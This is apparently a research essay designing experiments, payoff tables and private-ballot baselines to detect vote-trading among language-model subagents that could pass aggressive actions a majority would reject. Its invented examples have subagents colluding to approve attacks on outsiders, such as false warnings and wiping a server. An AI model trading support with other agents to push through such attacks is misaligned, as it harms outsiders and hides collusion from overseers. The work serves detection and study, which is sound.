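# Experiments to detect support-trading among language-model subagents

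## Support-trading inside an AI agent made of several models

A *composite agent* is an AI agent built from several language models. Each model has its own task, the models confer, and a rule combines their opinions into a single decision about what the agent does. Each component that has its own objective and a say in the decision is a *subagent*. Subagents that disagree can still help each other through *support-trading*, in which one backs a proposal that sets back its own objective in return for support on something that matters more to that objective. Political scientists call this logrolling or vote-trading when legislators do it. Support-trading could make a composite agent more aggressive towards outsiders than a majority of its subagents would choose if they settled each issue separately.

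In an invented example, a composite agent runs a small web-hosting company. The sales subagent's objective is to increase the number of customers, the security subagent's is to keep intrusions down, and the finance subagent's is to increase the cash balance. They vote on every proposed action, and an action needs two of the three votes to pass. The sales subagent proposes sending a rival's customers false warnings that the rival is about to close. The security subagent proposes breaking into an outside server and wiping it because somebody has used it to probe the company's machines. Each proposal harms an outsider and works against the objectives of two of the three subagents. The warnings would provoke retaliation and so more intrusions, and wiping the server would bring bad press and drive customers away. Both would also lead to legal bills that reduce the cash balance.

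If every subagent judges each proposal by its own objective, both proposals fail by two votes to one. If the sales subagent instead votes for wiping the server in exchange for the security subagent's vote for the warnings, both pass by two to one. The trade benefits the sales subagent if the warnings bring in more customers than the bad press drives off, and the security subagent if wiping the server prevents more intrusions than the retaliation causes. The company ends up attacking two outsiders, though each attack goes against the objectives of the finance subagent and one of the trading partners.

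### Sincere votes and traded votes

A *sincere vote* is the vote a subagent would cast on a proposal if it considered only that proposal and its own objective. *Ordinary aggregation* combines sincere votes by a fixed rule, with no exchange of support. Let u_i(p) be the value of proposal p to subagent i, and u_i(s) the value to i of leaving things as they are. Ordinary aggregation passes p when the number of subagents with u_i(p) > u_i(s) reaches the threshold q, which is two in the hosting company. A *costly vote* is a vote for an outcome that lowers the voter's own payoff, and a *pivotal vote* is one that changes whether the proposal passes. *Logrolled aggression* is aggressive action that passes because subagents traded support and that would have failed under sincere voting.

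Pivotal votes matter because a vote that changes nothing is worth nothing to the buyer. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a survey of the theory, trace this point to the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams: if a trade leaves both parties strictly better off at once, each side must hand over a pivotal vote. (A subagent building up goodwill for later might still give away a vote that decides nothing.)

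The definition of a sincere vote also assumes that the value of one proposal does not depend on whether the other passes. Casella and Macé make the same assumption and call such preferences separable. This assumption can fail. If the rival owned the outside server, for example, wiping it would weaken the retaliation that the warnings provoke. The security subagent might then favour the two attacks together but oppose the warnings on their own. Its two yes votes would look like half of a bargain even though no bargain had taken place.

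An *explicit trade* is an exchange of support that the parties state to each other. An *implicit trade* has no stated deal, and the parties instead expect support in return or vote on bundled proposals. The distinction goes back to Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They expected explicit trades wherever a fairly small number of people vote publicly on a continuing series of measures, since members can then arrange deals and check that others keep them, which they can't do under a secret ballot. They used "implicit logrolling" only for the bundled kind, in which a party assembles a programme and a voter who cares intensely about one item accepts the rest.

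Bundling makes trades harder to detect. If the hosting company's subagents had voted on a single motion containing both attacks, the sales and security subagents would each have gained from the motion as a whole, and the record would show no votes against a subagent's own interests. If one subagent instead does another an unspoken favour, and the other returns it a week later, the record does show such votes, but no messages arranging the trade.

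Negotiation researchers use "logrolling" in a milder sense. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the word to mean giving way on issues one values less to gain on issues one values more, and its example is two agents dividing three books, a hat and two balls. Both agents take part in the negotiation, and neither is outvoted. The hosting company's trade is different because it leaves the finance subagent and two outsiders worse off.

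Trading can also reduce aggression. Buchanan and Tullock defended some trading because majority voting ignores how strongly people feel. On their account, trading changes an outcome only when the minority cares more about the issue than the majority does, and that minority might be the side resisting an aggressive action. Suppose a lawsuit over the false warnings could wipe out the company's cash, but the other two subagents mildly favoured sending them. The finance subagent could offer one of them support on another issue in return for a vote against. An experiment therefore has to allow for trading to lower aggression as well as raise it.

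Their best-known example shows how the total can still run too high. A hundred farmers share the cost of repairing local roads, and each road serves only four or five of them. If they vote on each repair separately, every repair fails. So the farmers on each road trade votes with others until they have a majority, and each group counts only the cost of the repairs in its own bargain. But everyone also pays for the repairs in the other bargains that pass. The township ends up maintaining every road to a higher standard than makes sense even for the farmers who live along it.

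Riker and Brams later constructed a case with three voters and six proposals in which every trade benefits both traders, yet all three voters finish worse off than if nobody had traded. Their traders vote proposals down, while the farmers vote them through, but in both cases the losses arise because each bargain harms people outside it. In the hosting company, not everyone loses, since both trading partners come out ahead. Logrolled aggression requires only that the attack would have failed under sincere voting. An experimenter would have to measure separately whether the composite agent as a whole loses from the attack.

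### Where the objectives come from, and who decides

The simplest way to give subagents different objectives is to write them different instructions. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), each agent gets a role and a description of it in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before any task, and later votes for one of the listed solutions by number. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives through separate calls, each told to get the most for its own constituency. Developers can also train different objectives into the models. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) used *fine-tuning*, which continues a finished model's training on chosen examples, to build the commitments of different political parties into agents that negotiate a coalition. Reinforcement learning,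 which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, could do the same with a separate score for each subagent. Another option could be to combine models from different companies.

Agents can develop different goals because of what they read. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which every agent in a run used the same model but served a different employee. Two of the agents received private messages saying that their employees refused to work with a certain colleague, and nearly all the agents that received such messages adopted the refusal as a goal. Conflicts can also arise without a developer intending them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift" in teams of specialised agents, where one agent puts its role ahead of the overall task. Its example is a verifier that delays the work by insisting on answers that are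 beyond doubt.

The decision rule determines what subagents can trade. Under majority rule, a subagent can trade its vote when a proposal is one vote short of passing. If some subagents hold vetoes, the proposer needs every one of them not to use it. Working systems already include vetoes. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a committee of language models reviews each piece of work. A single vote of "Malicious" fails the work, and a single "Reject" sends it back for revision.

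Other systems have a chair. For example, one set of prompts in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) instructs a representative agent to merge all the other agents' views into one conclusion. Subagents under such a chair have no votes to trade, but they could still trade recommendations, and the chair could do the bundling itself.

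### Snyder's theory of overexpansion

The idea that a bargain among the parts can make the whole more belligerent comes from the study of empires. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asked why industrial great powers so often expanded past the point where it benefited them. In his account, groups with narrow interests in imperial conquest, military preparation or economic self-sufficiency could not rule alone, so they traded support, or logrolled, and the governing coalition adopted all its members' programmes. To persuade everyone else, the groups and the statesmen who brokered between them argued that only expansion could keep the country safe. Many of them came to believe it, which made the policy hard to reverse when it failed.

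Germany before 1914 is the clearest illustration. The blog post *Quote of the day* (2013) reprints a passage in which Snyder lists what each group obtained. The landowning Junkers wanted high grain prices and secured tariffs at Russia's expense. Heavy industry and the navy secured a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army had its plan for an offensive war, which gave most of the remaining powers a reason to line up against Germany. Germany therefore acquired the enemies made by every group's programme at once. Robert Kelly, in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, makes the strong form of the claim, that none of the groups really wanted a war, yet their demands added up to a more extreme ideology than any of them had intended.

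Snyder's other cases are Japan between the world wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after the Second World War and the United States during the Cold War. In all five cases, he compared his account with two rival explanations: misperception by leaders, and realism, which attributes expansion to the pressures states put on each other.

The most damaging objection to this evidence is that another explanation also fits the same events. A commenter on *Quote of the day* cites the realist John Mearsheimer, who held that Germany's decision for war in 1914 was "a calculated risk" that nearly succeeded. If he is right, a government with no factions might have taken the same gamble, and the best example of logrolling would no longer count as one. Kelly adds that the theory is almost too complicated, that it does not cover empires before industrialisation, and that only one of the five cases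 is non-Western. Nobody can rerun 1914 with the army, the Junkers and the navy deciding each policy separately, so the historical record does little to settle the dispute.

An experiment with subagents can do that rerun for one link in Snyder's chain. The experimenter knows each subagent's objective, having assigned it, and can hold the proposals fixed while allowing or preventing trading. If aggressive proposals pass only when the subagents can trade, the logrolling step works as Snyder described, at least among language models in that setting. The experiment would not test the effects of late industrialisation, nationalist propaganda or the reactions of rival states, and a positive result would not bear on the argument about imperial Germany.

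### The detection problem

Suppose the hosting company's log shows that the false warnings went out on a two-to-one vote, with the security subagent in favour. At least four explanations would fit the same action and tally. The security subagent may have had its own reason to want the rival gone, making the majority sincere. The sales subagent may have persuaded it that retaliation was unlikely. It may have agreed with whoever spoke first. *FinCom* (2026) describes a simulated investment committee designed to counter this habit, because agents tend to align with earlier reasoning when they should be checking it. Or the security subagent may have voted yes in exchange for support for its own attack.

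The last history differs from the others in what would have happened without a trade. Logrolled aggression occurred if the proposal would have failed on sincere votes, and if a pivotal vote for it went against the voter's own interests and depended on getting something in return. A final tally doesn't establish either condition, and an offer in the message log isn't enough evidence, because the subagent that received the offer might have voted the same way without it.

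Researchers who study legislatures have the same problem because, as Casella and Macé note, there are no direct measures of vote trading, so they have to infer it from whatever they can observe. Experimenters with language models have an advantage because they can give a copy of the subagent the same proposal in a *private ballot*, a vote that nobody else sees and that has no later consequences, and compare the copy's answer with the subagent's vote in the group.

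Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that tests the whole hypothesis, though they may have missed one. The closest is Ali's, in which GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left some constituency worse off. Under unanimity, two passed, and both left everyone better off. Each game ended with one vote on one plan, so no representative could return support with a vote on another issue. A majority can evidently harm a minority without trading support across votes, so harm to the outvoted party is poor evidence of such a trade.

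A later set of 60 games, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B under unanimity, is a more useful baseline. Ali ran each game in two versions. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83. Sincere voters would vote the same way. But Ali had already screened the model for this ability, so other models may be less consistent.

Taraz and colleagues did observe unprompted offers of exchange. Two agents in each simulated office competed for the same assignment, and 31 of 180 such agents promised the other's employee a favour, such as help with a review. The rate ranged from 11 of 20 agents running Claude Opus 5 to none of those running GPT-5.6 Sol. Few of the offers were conditional on the other side giving way, and in only one run did the receiving agent cite a favour among its reasons for conceding. The models therefore proposed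 something like a trade, but their offers won almost no concessions. The dispute was also about staffing, with no vote and no outsider to attack.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents vote on a series of proposed packages and see the history of completed rounds before each vote. A voter could therefore reward a proposer for past support. But each vote covers a whole package, so a yes vote may only mean that the voter found that package good enough.

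## Payoff tables for comparing traded and majority-backed aggression

A test of support-trading needs several proposals with a separate vote on each, which Ali's games lacked. It also needs payoffs that let the experimenter predict what sincere subagents and traders would each do. Tables A and B below show two constructed examples of such games. Their numbers are not results.

The games reuse the hosting company's sales, security and finance subagents. In each game, the subagents vote one at a time on six aggressive actions, such as flooding a rival's website with traffic, and an action passes with two of the three votes. If an action passes, each subagent's score changes by the amount in the table; otherwise, no score changes. Scores add up across actions, so the value of one action doesn't depend on whether another passes. Every subagent sees the whole table.

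### Table A: attacks that pass only through trades

Table A uses the six possible orderings of 5, -3 and -6.

| Action | Sales | Security | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | -3 | -6 |
| A2 | 5 | -6 | -3 |
| A3 | -3 | 5 | -6 |
| A4 | -6 | 5 | -3 |
| A5 | -3 | -6 | 5 |
| A6 | -6 | -3 | 5 |

Each attack helps one subagent and hurts two. Sincere voting therefore rejects all six by two votes to one, and everyone ends with zero.

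Sales and security can both do better than that by trading votes. If security votes for A1 in exchange for sales voting for A3, both attacks pass. Each trader gains 5 from the attack it wanted and loses only 3 from the other, for a net gain of 2, while finance loses 6 from each attack, or 12 in total. Sales and finance can make the same kind of deal over A2 and A5, in which security loses 12, and security and finance can make one over A4 and A6, in which sales loses 12. After all three deals, six attacks have passed by two votes to one. Each subagent has gained 2 from each of its own deals and lost 12 from the deal between the other two, for a net payoff of -8.

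No subagent can avoid this outcome by refusing to trade. If sales refuses, security and finance can still make their deal, which leaves sales with -12 and the other two with 2 each. This is a three-way prisoner's dilemma, because each subagent does better by trading regardless of what the others do, but all three do worse when everyone trades than when no one does.

The prediction depends on when trading stops. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2015) models pairs of voters who keep swapping votes until no pair can gain from another swap. Under that rule, trading in Table A would continue after the first three swaps. Sales and security could agree to stop A2 and A4, since each would give up a gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 6. The other two pairs could make matching deals, and after these three additional swaps nothing passes and everyone is back at zero. An experimenter who let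 trading continue might therefore find no aggression in the final outcome, despite many trades.

Lowering the 6 to a 4 would remove these later deals, but 5 would then exceed both losses, and each pair would have a second profitable swap from the start. It is simpler to allow each pair one swap covering two actions and to hold the votes on those actions at once. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, use immediate votes in their simulated committees, so a later deal can't reopen a settled question. (The prediction also assumes that traders keep their promises.)

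### Table B: attacks that a majority supports

Table B uses the six orderings of 3, 1 and -8.

| Action | Sales | Security | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3 | 1 | -8 |
| B2 | 3 | -8 | 1 |
| B3 | 1 | 3 | -8 |
| B4 | -8 | 3 | 1 |
| B5 | 1 | -8 | 3 |
| B6 | -8 | 1 | 3 |

In Table B, two subagents gain from every attack, so sincere voting passes all six by two votes to one. Each subagent gains 3 twice, gains 1 twice and loses 8 twice, again for a total of -8. Someone who saw only the final actions, scores and tallies could not tell this game from Table A after trading. But every yes vote in Table B came from a subagent that gained from the attack, while in Table A one of the two yes votes on each attack came from a subagent that lost 3 by it.

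In Table B, the profitable trades are exchanges of "no" votes. Sales loses 8 from B6 and gains only 1 from B5, while security loses 8 from B5 and gains only 1 from B6. If both vote against both attacks, each gives up 1 to avoid losing 8, a net gain of 7, and finance loses the 3 it would have gained from each attack. Sales and finance can make the same trade on B3 and B4, and security and finance can make it on B1 and B2. After all three trades, no attack passes, and each subagent ends with 0 instead of -8.

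The limit of two actions per deal matters here as well. Without it, sales and security would also stop B2 and B4, where each gives up 3 to save 8. They would finish with 4 each. Finance would have -16 from the two remaining attacks and nothing left to trade for a vote against them. Trading would still have cut the number of attacks, in this case from six to two.

Running both tables helps rule out simpler explanations, because trading raises the number of attacks from zero to six in Table A and lowers it from six to zero in Table B. If conversation merely made the subagents more willing to approve things, more attacks would pass in Table A, but all six would still pass in Table B. If it made them more cautious, some of Table B's attacks might fail, but none of Table A's would start to pass. A subagent that does whatever its colleagues ask could still produce both patterns, and detecting this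 requires a third game.

### A control in which swapping doesn't pay

The third game is a control that replaces each 5 in Table A with a 2. Sincere voting still rejects everything, and each attack still hurts the same two subagents by the same amounts. But a trader gains 2 and loses 3, so every swap leaves each partner worse off by 1. Subagents that trade to raise their scores should therefore stop, while those that comply with any request or make deals out of habit should continue. The attacks that pass in this control indicate roughly how much of Table A's aggression could occur without profitable exchange.

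The control also gives each subagent less reason to push for its own attacks, so fewer attacks might pass just because nobody argued hard for them. A second control could keep one subagent's gain from each attack at 5 and raise each of the others' loss from 3 to 6. Each partner in a swap would again lose 1, but the subagents would have as much reason to push for their own attacks as they do in Table A.

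The arithmetic is easier to see in general form. Let an attack bring its supporter g and cost the other two s and l, where s is the smaller loss. A swap gains each partner g - s. If all six attacks pass, each subagent ends with 2(g - s - l). Trading is therefore profitable for each pair and harmful to everyone once all pairs have done it when

s < g < s + l.

The 5 in Table A lies between 3 and 9, while the control's 2 is too low to make trading worthwhile. If the experimenter raised the 5 to 10, the swaps would still get all six attacks approved, but every subagent would end with a payoff of 2. This version is worth running because trading would make the composite agent more aggressive while benefiting all its subagents, which would separate trading's effect on aggression from its effect on the subagents' welfare.

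Casella and Macé point out that the logic of these trades depends only on how each voter ranks the possible combinations of passed and failed proposals. An experimenter can therefore vary the numbers between runs, within limits that preserve the rankings, so that a model can't settle into a habit with one table. Charroin and Vanberg similarly had human participants play nine games and an equivalent variant of each. They also removed negative payoffs by rewarding a participant when an unwanted project failed. In Table A, security would receive 3 when A1 fails instead of losing 3 when A1 passes. This change leaves the incentives the same and would show whether a model reacts to the minus sign.

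The attack descriptions also need rotating across the rows. A model may be less likely to wipe a server than to spread a rumour even when the payoffs are the same, and if wiping the server is always A1, that difference will look like an effect of A1's payoffs.

### Three subagents or five

Each deal in Table A is more aggressive than a majority would choose issue by issue, but a majority does want each deal as a package. For example, sales and security, two of the three subagents, both prefer A1 and A3 together to neither. Miller notes in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that two traders always form a majority in a three-member body but not in a larger one. No subagent wants all three deals combined.

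A game with five subagents can avoid this ambiguity. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three proposals, and reversing all its signs turns it into a constructed game about attacks:

| Action | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Subagent 4 | Subagent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | -4 | 7 | -1 | 1 | -4 |
| F2 | -1 | -1 | 4 | -4 | 1 |
| F3 | 3 | -4 | -2 | 2 | -2 |

Under sincere voting, each attack fails by three votes to two. If subagent 1 votes for F2 in exchange for subagent 3's vote for F3, both attacks pass by three to two and each trader gains 2. The others get -5, -2 and -1, so three of the five would have preferred neither attack. Other pairs can make further swaps, but in the original example every possible sequence of swaps ends at the corresponding outcome. The composite agent ends up more aggressive than a majority wants, because a majority opposes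 each attack separately and also the two together.

In a larger group, though, trading between pairs may never start. In another of their examples, each of five proposals gives one voter 10 and takes 1 from each of the other four. Everyone would gain 6 if all five passed, but each proposal fails by four votes to one, so no single vote is pivotal and no pair can change a result by trading. With three subagents, any attack that has one supporter is exactly one vote short. A researcher could therefore begin with three and follow up with the five-subagent game if trading appears.

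### The paradox of vote trading

Both tables are modelled on a case with three voters and six proposals from Riker and Brams (1973), *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. Each proposal gives the three voters payoffs of 3, 2 and -4, in a different order each time. Under sincere voting every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter ends with 2. Casella and Macé follow the trades in sequence. First, voters 2 and 3 exchange votes so that two proposals fail. Each forgoes a gain of 2 but avoids a loss of 4, and so rises from 2 to 4, while voter 1 falls to -4. Voters 1 and 2 then defeat two more proposals, leaving voter 2 with 6 and the others with -2 each. Finally, voters 1 and 3 defeat the last two, and everyone ends with 0 instead of 2, although every trade benefited both traders.

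In both the original example and Table B, each pair exchanges "no" votes until nothing passes, but in Table B the trades leave everyone 8 better off because the loss from each proposal is larger. In the original example the loss is 4, which is less than the combined gains of 3 and 2, so each proposal is good for the group and defeating it leaves the group worse off. The loss of 8 in Table B exceeds the combined gains of 3 and 1, so the group benefits when the attacks are defeated. Table A produces the paradox in reverse, because members trade "yes" votes and pass proposals that are bad for the group.

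In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described how American tariff legislation, meant to favour a few deserving industries, protected so many that the policy lost its point. Riker and Brams wanted to explain when this kind of failure happens, and they concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading can leave everyone worse off. Their six-proposal example doesn't support the claim about occasional trading, because its first trade gives the two traders 2 each and takes 6 from the third voter. The first swap in Table A gives the traders 4 jointly and takes 12 from the third subagent, while the first swap in Table B gives the traders 14 and takes only 6. How much harm a single trade does depends on the payoffs, so the number of trades in a run is a poor guide to the total harm.

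The paradox also depends on the order of trades. If voters 2 and 3 follow their first deal with a second one between themselves, they can finish with 5 each, more than they would have had without trading, while voter 1 finishes with -8. No pair can then gain from another trade, and neither can all three together. An experimenter who leaves the order open will get a mixture of such outcomes, which is another reason to allow each pair only one swap.

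The paradox also depends on larger groups being unable to bargain. In a later paper with the same main title, *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) let groups of any size strike deals. They prove that some sequence of trades always reaches a stable outcome, and that any such outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In Table A, three subagents in a shared conversation could agree to drop all six attacks, and each would end up 8 better off than after the three separate deals. Giving some runs only private channels between pairs, and others a channel that includes everyone, would show whether subagents find that agreement.

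Even so, Pareto optimality is a weak assurance. After the first swap in Table A, sales and security have 2 each and finance has -12. That outcome is Pareto optimal because any change that helped finance would leave one of the traders worse off. A Pareto-optimal outcome can therefore include two attacks that sincere voting would have stopped.

The theory so far gives little support for the idea that more far-sighted voters would avoid the trap. Casella and Macé model traders who judge each deal by where the whole chain of deals will end. For some sets of preferences, these traders cannot reach a stable outcome, whereas short-sighted traders always can. They caution that other definitions of foresight might give better results. In Table A, a far-sighted subagent could foresee the -8 but would still gain 2 from each of its own swaps, so foresight would help only if it led all three to make a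 joint agreement.

### When trading helps the group

The case for vote trading begins with an analogy to markets. In Miller's summary of Buchanan and Tullock, the right to vote on an issue is an economic good, and exchanging it generally leads to a better outcome for society, though not the best possible one. The analogy fails because a vote, unlike a loaf of bread, is useful to its buyer only if it is pivotal, which depends on how everyone else's votes are distributed. Casella and Macé add that each trade also helps or harms voters who took no part in it, and that the benefits do not necessarily outweigh the harms.

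Trading can help, however. Suppose every voter has one favourite proposal and mildly dislikes all the others. A majority would reject each proposal, yet passing them all would benefit everyone if each voter gains more from their favourite than they lose from all the others combined. The same is true of the version of Table A with a 10 in place of the 5. The dispute is therefore about how often such cases arise, and recent work has studied this with proofs for special cases and with simulations.

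Casella and Palfrey proved in 2015 that with only two proposals, trading between pairs always ends in a Pareto optimal outcome, and that if trading changes the result, a majority prefers the new one. The guarantee fails for larger numbers of proposals. So an experiment with two attacks could detect logrolled aggression, but it could not reproduce the paradox if trading ran until no pair could gain.

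More proposals also make trading more harmful on average in simulations of majority rule. Charroin and Vanberg drew 10,000 random payoff tables for each combination of committee size and number of proposals, with gains and losses equally likely, and let simulated members make whichever deal raised their own payoffs most. They measured results in units of the average payoff from sincere voting under unanimity. With three members, sincere majority voting scored 2, and trading lowered this to 1.84 with 3 proposals and 1.52 with 18. Under unanimity, trading raised the score from 1 to 1.24 with 3 proposals and 1.87 with 18, because a deal that needs everyone's vote can't pass if it harms anyone. With five members and 18 proposals, trading lowered the majority-rule score by more, from 6 to 2.98.

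An agent that makes hundreds of decisions gives its subagents many more chances to trade than a committee with three projects, so these results are a reason for concern about majority rule in composite agents. However, they come from randomly drawn payoffs and members who never consider others' losses, and language models may not behave like that. Running Table A under unanimity would be a useful comparison. Each attack lowers the three subagents' combined payoff by 4, so any bundle leaves at least one of them worse off, and payoff-maximising subagents should pass nothing even if they can trade freely.

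In all these models, voters know each other's preferences. Jones (2024) drops that assumption in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*. His voters know how preferences are distributed in the group but not what their trading partner wants, so a voter may trade for a vote that would have gone their way anyway. He counted a trade as beneficial if it raised the group's expected total payoff. In a hypothetical committee built from American survey answers about economic inequality and government regulation, about 38.5% of trades were beneficial. In a group made up mostly of people with strong feelings on both sides, no trades were beneficial. The share rose to about 95% in a deliberately skewed case where opponents tended to feel strongly and supporters barely cared. This case resembles Table B, where trading protects the subagent that would lose 8 from two that would gain little.

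The evidence therefore leans against the view that trading improves group decisions under majority rule. Casella and Macé similarly find in their survey that gains over no trading depend on strong and restrictive assumptions. But the exceptions are large enough that an experimenter should not treat a trade as harmful just because it occurred.

Jones's model also raises the question of what the subagents should know about each other's payoffs. If each sees only its own column of Table A, sales can't know that security loses less from A1 than from A2, and it may ask for the wrong vote. The subagents could tell each other, but they would have reason to exaggerate their losses from a vote. Showing every subagent the full table in the first experiment avoids this problem. A later experiment could hide the other subagents' columns to test whether they can find profitable trades when they have to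 learn each other's interests through conversation.

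## Measuring how each subagent votes on its own

In Table A, a vote for A1 goes against security's payoffs, but it is a concession only if security would have voted no if it had nobody to bargain with. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how security votes on A1 when no other subagent can influence it or return the favour. The baseline can come from the payoffs the experimenter assigned or from the model's votes in private ballots.

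*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that assigns preferences to voters, but it reports no results from language models. The benchmark's program has the voter's true ranking of the options and everyone else's ballots, so it can try every ballot the voter could cast and find any that would give the voter a better result than a sincere one. It can then classify the voter's answer as sincere, insincere and profitable, insincere with no gain, or invalid. In Table A, the sign of each payoff gives the sincere vote. This baseline is exact, but it predicts a model's votes only if the model tries to earn points.

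Experimenters can avoid that assumption by using private ballots. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) compares the decisions four agents each make from the scenario alone with those they make after seeing public comments or recommendations from their peers.

The two baselines can disagree. If security votes for A1 in most of its private ballots, its vote for A1 in the group is weak evidence of a trade, even though A1 lowers its payoff. In Table B, security gains 1 from B1, so the payoffs predict a yes, but a model that dislikes attacks may vote no in private. If it then votes yes in the group, something in the group changed its vote, and the payoffs alone would not reveal that change. The clearest candidate for a traded vote is a yes in the group where both baselines predict a no.

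### Running the ballots

The experimenter starts a fresh copy of the security subagent with the system prompt it will have in the main runs, describes A1 and its effect on security's score, and asks how it would vote if its vote alone decided the outcome. The experimenter leaves the other five actions out of the prompt, because a copy that saw A3 might support A1 to invite a favour in return. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) isolated their models by turning off memory, limiting each trial to one request and one reply, opening a new session for each trial, and checking that the system prompt was empty. A subagent needs a system prompt, so the experimenter instead checks that it contains the subagent's objective and nothing about earlier runs.

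Every subagent sees the whole table in the main runs, so a second batch of private ballots could show the full row for A1, including what sales would gain. If security votes yes more often in that batch than in the first, it is probably giving weight to sales's gain out of generosity, which requires no trade. In that case, the full-row ballots are the fairer comparison with the main runs.

The prompt should leave out the other subagents' messages and votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), several models answered questions and voted on the best answer. When they could see earlier votes, the group chose the first answer to receive a vote in 67.8% of cases, compared with 54.1% when they could not. The prompt can also promise secrecy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a single sentence to describe the ballot either as secret or as named and visible to the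 group.

Next, the experimenter shuffles the order and labels of the options, because repeating the same prompt won't expose a bias that the prompt itself creates. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons, but reversing the order of the two options flipped almost 9% of its choices. *GYROval* (2026) reports that warning the model about the bias doesn't remove it, and recommends presenting the options in every order, even though this doubles the calls for a two-option question.

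A "yes" can also reflect a bias toward the word or toward affirming whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these influences by varying the direction of the question, the answer labels and their printed order. For A1, half the ballots would ask whether the company should carry out the attack and half whether it should refrain. Half would use "yes" and "no" as labels and half neutral letters, and half would list the option that approves the attack first. These choices combine to give eight versions, each run five times for a total of 40 calls. The experimenter would count every answer in favour of the attack as a yes vote, whatever its label.

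Table B needs this care most. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias matters mainly when two options are close in value, as they are for a subagent that gains only 1 from an attack. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no questions in all the models it covered, and this lean could hide a majority that the payoffs predict.

### Two yes votes in 40 calls

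Suppose security votes for A1 in 2 of the 40 calls. The estimated probability of a yes vote is 2/40, or 5%. The usual 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from -1.8% to 11.8%, but a probability can't be negative. If security had never voted yes, the interval would have had zero width, even though 40 calls can't prove that it never would.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found them too narrow in small samples. Even with 100 observations, a 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also adopts for yes-or-no data. With p as the observed share, n as the number of calls and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

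(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 2 votes in 40 this gives 1.4% to 16.5%.

That interval treats the calls as 40 independent observations, but five calls with the same wording may be close to one observation repeated. Suppose the security subagent votes yes in all five calls of one version and never in the other seven versions. The formula gives 5.5% to 26.1% for 5 yes votes in 40. If each version counts as one observation, there is one yes in eight, and the interval is 2.2% to 47.1%. Extra calls are therefore more useful for testing new wordings and payoff variants than for repeating existing ones.

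The interval's width matters because random yes votes can pass an attack without any trade. If sales votes for A1 95% of the time, and security and finance each vote for it 5% of the time, A1 will get at least two votes in about 9% of runs, assuming the votes are independent. If the true rate for security and finance is 16.5%, A1 will pass in 29% of runs, so an experimenter who saw it pass in a quarter of the main runs could not rule out chance. With 400 independent calls and the same 5% estimate, the interval would shrink to between 3.3% and 7.6%. A full baseline for Table A takes 720 calls at 40 per subagent and action, and would take 7,200 at 400.

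### Why a private vote may not follow the objective

A subagent that votes against its payoffs may have made an arithmetic mistake or may not be pursuing the payoffs. To tell which, the experimenter can ask another copy how A1 would change its score. If the copy answers incorrectly, that suggests the model misread its payoffs. A correct answer alongside a yes vote suggests that the model is ignoring its objective. *The Confidence Game* (2026) uses a similar check, in which an agent states the value of each option and the experimenters score whether its choice maximises those values. Agents passed 95.2% of the time in one of its protocols. In another, they lost most of the payoff they missed by failing to act on their own predictions.

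Another check is to multiply all the payoffs by ten. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that rescaling doesn't change a rational agent's best choice, so a model that changes its vote is responding to something other than the incentives.

The wording of an objective can also distort it. In *CAVEAT* (2026), shopping agents received two equally important preferences, such as a light laptop and a long battery life. They tended to favor whichever preference came first, in 45 of 50 purchases with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. A security subagent whose prompt mentions intrusions before costs may likewise neglect the costs. It may also matter whether the score belongs to the model. In an exploratory test in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a score for the model itself shifted its choices by about 6 percentage points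 for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while gains for a fictional character shifted them by about 1 and 3. The stakes weren't matched, but it seems safer to write "your score" than "the security department's score".

Some models acquire preferences in training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The second player always gets a higher payoff by defecting. GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people in an earlier experiment. Across six sets of payoffs, people's rate ranged from 15% to 50% and was higher when they gave up less by cooperating, while GPT-4o's stayed at 90% or above. A subagent like this might support another subagent's attack without getting anything in return.

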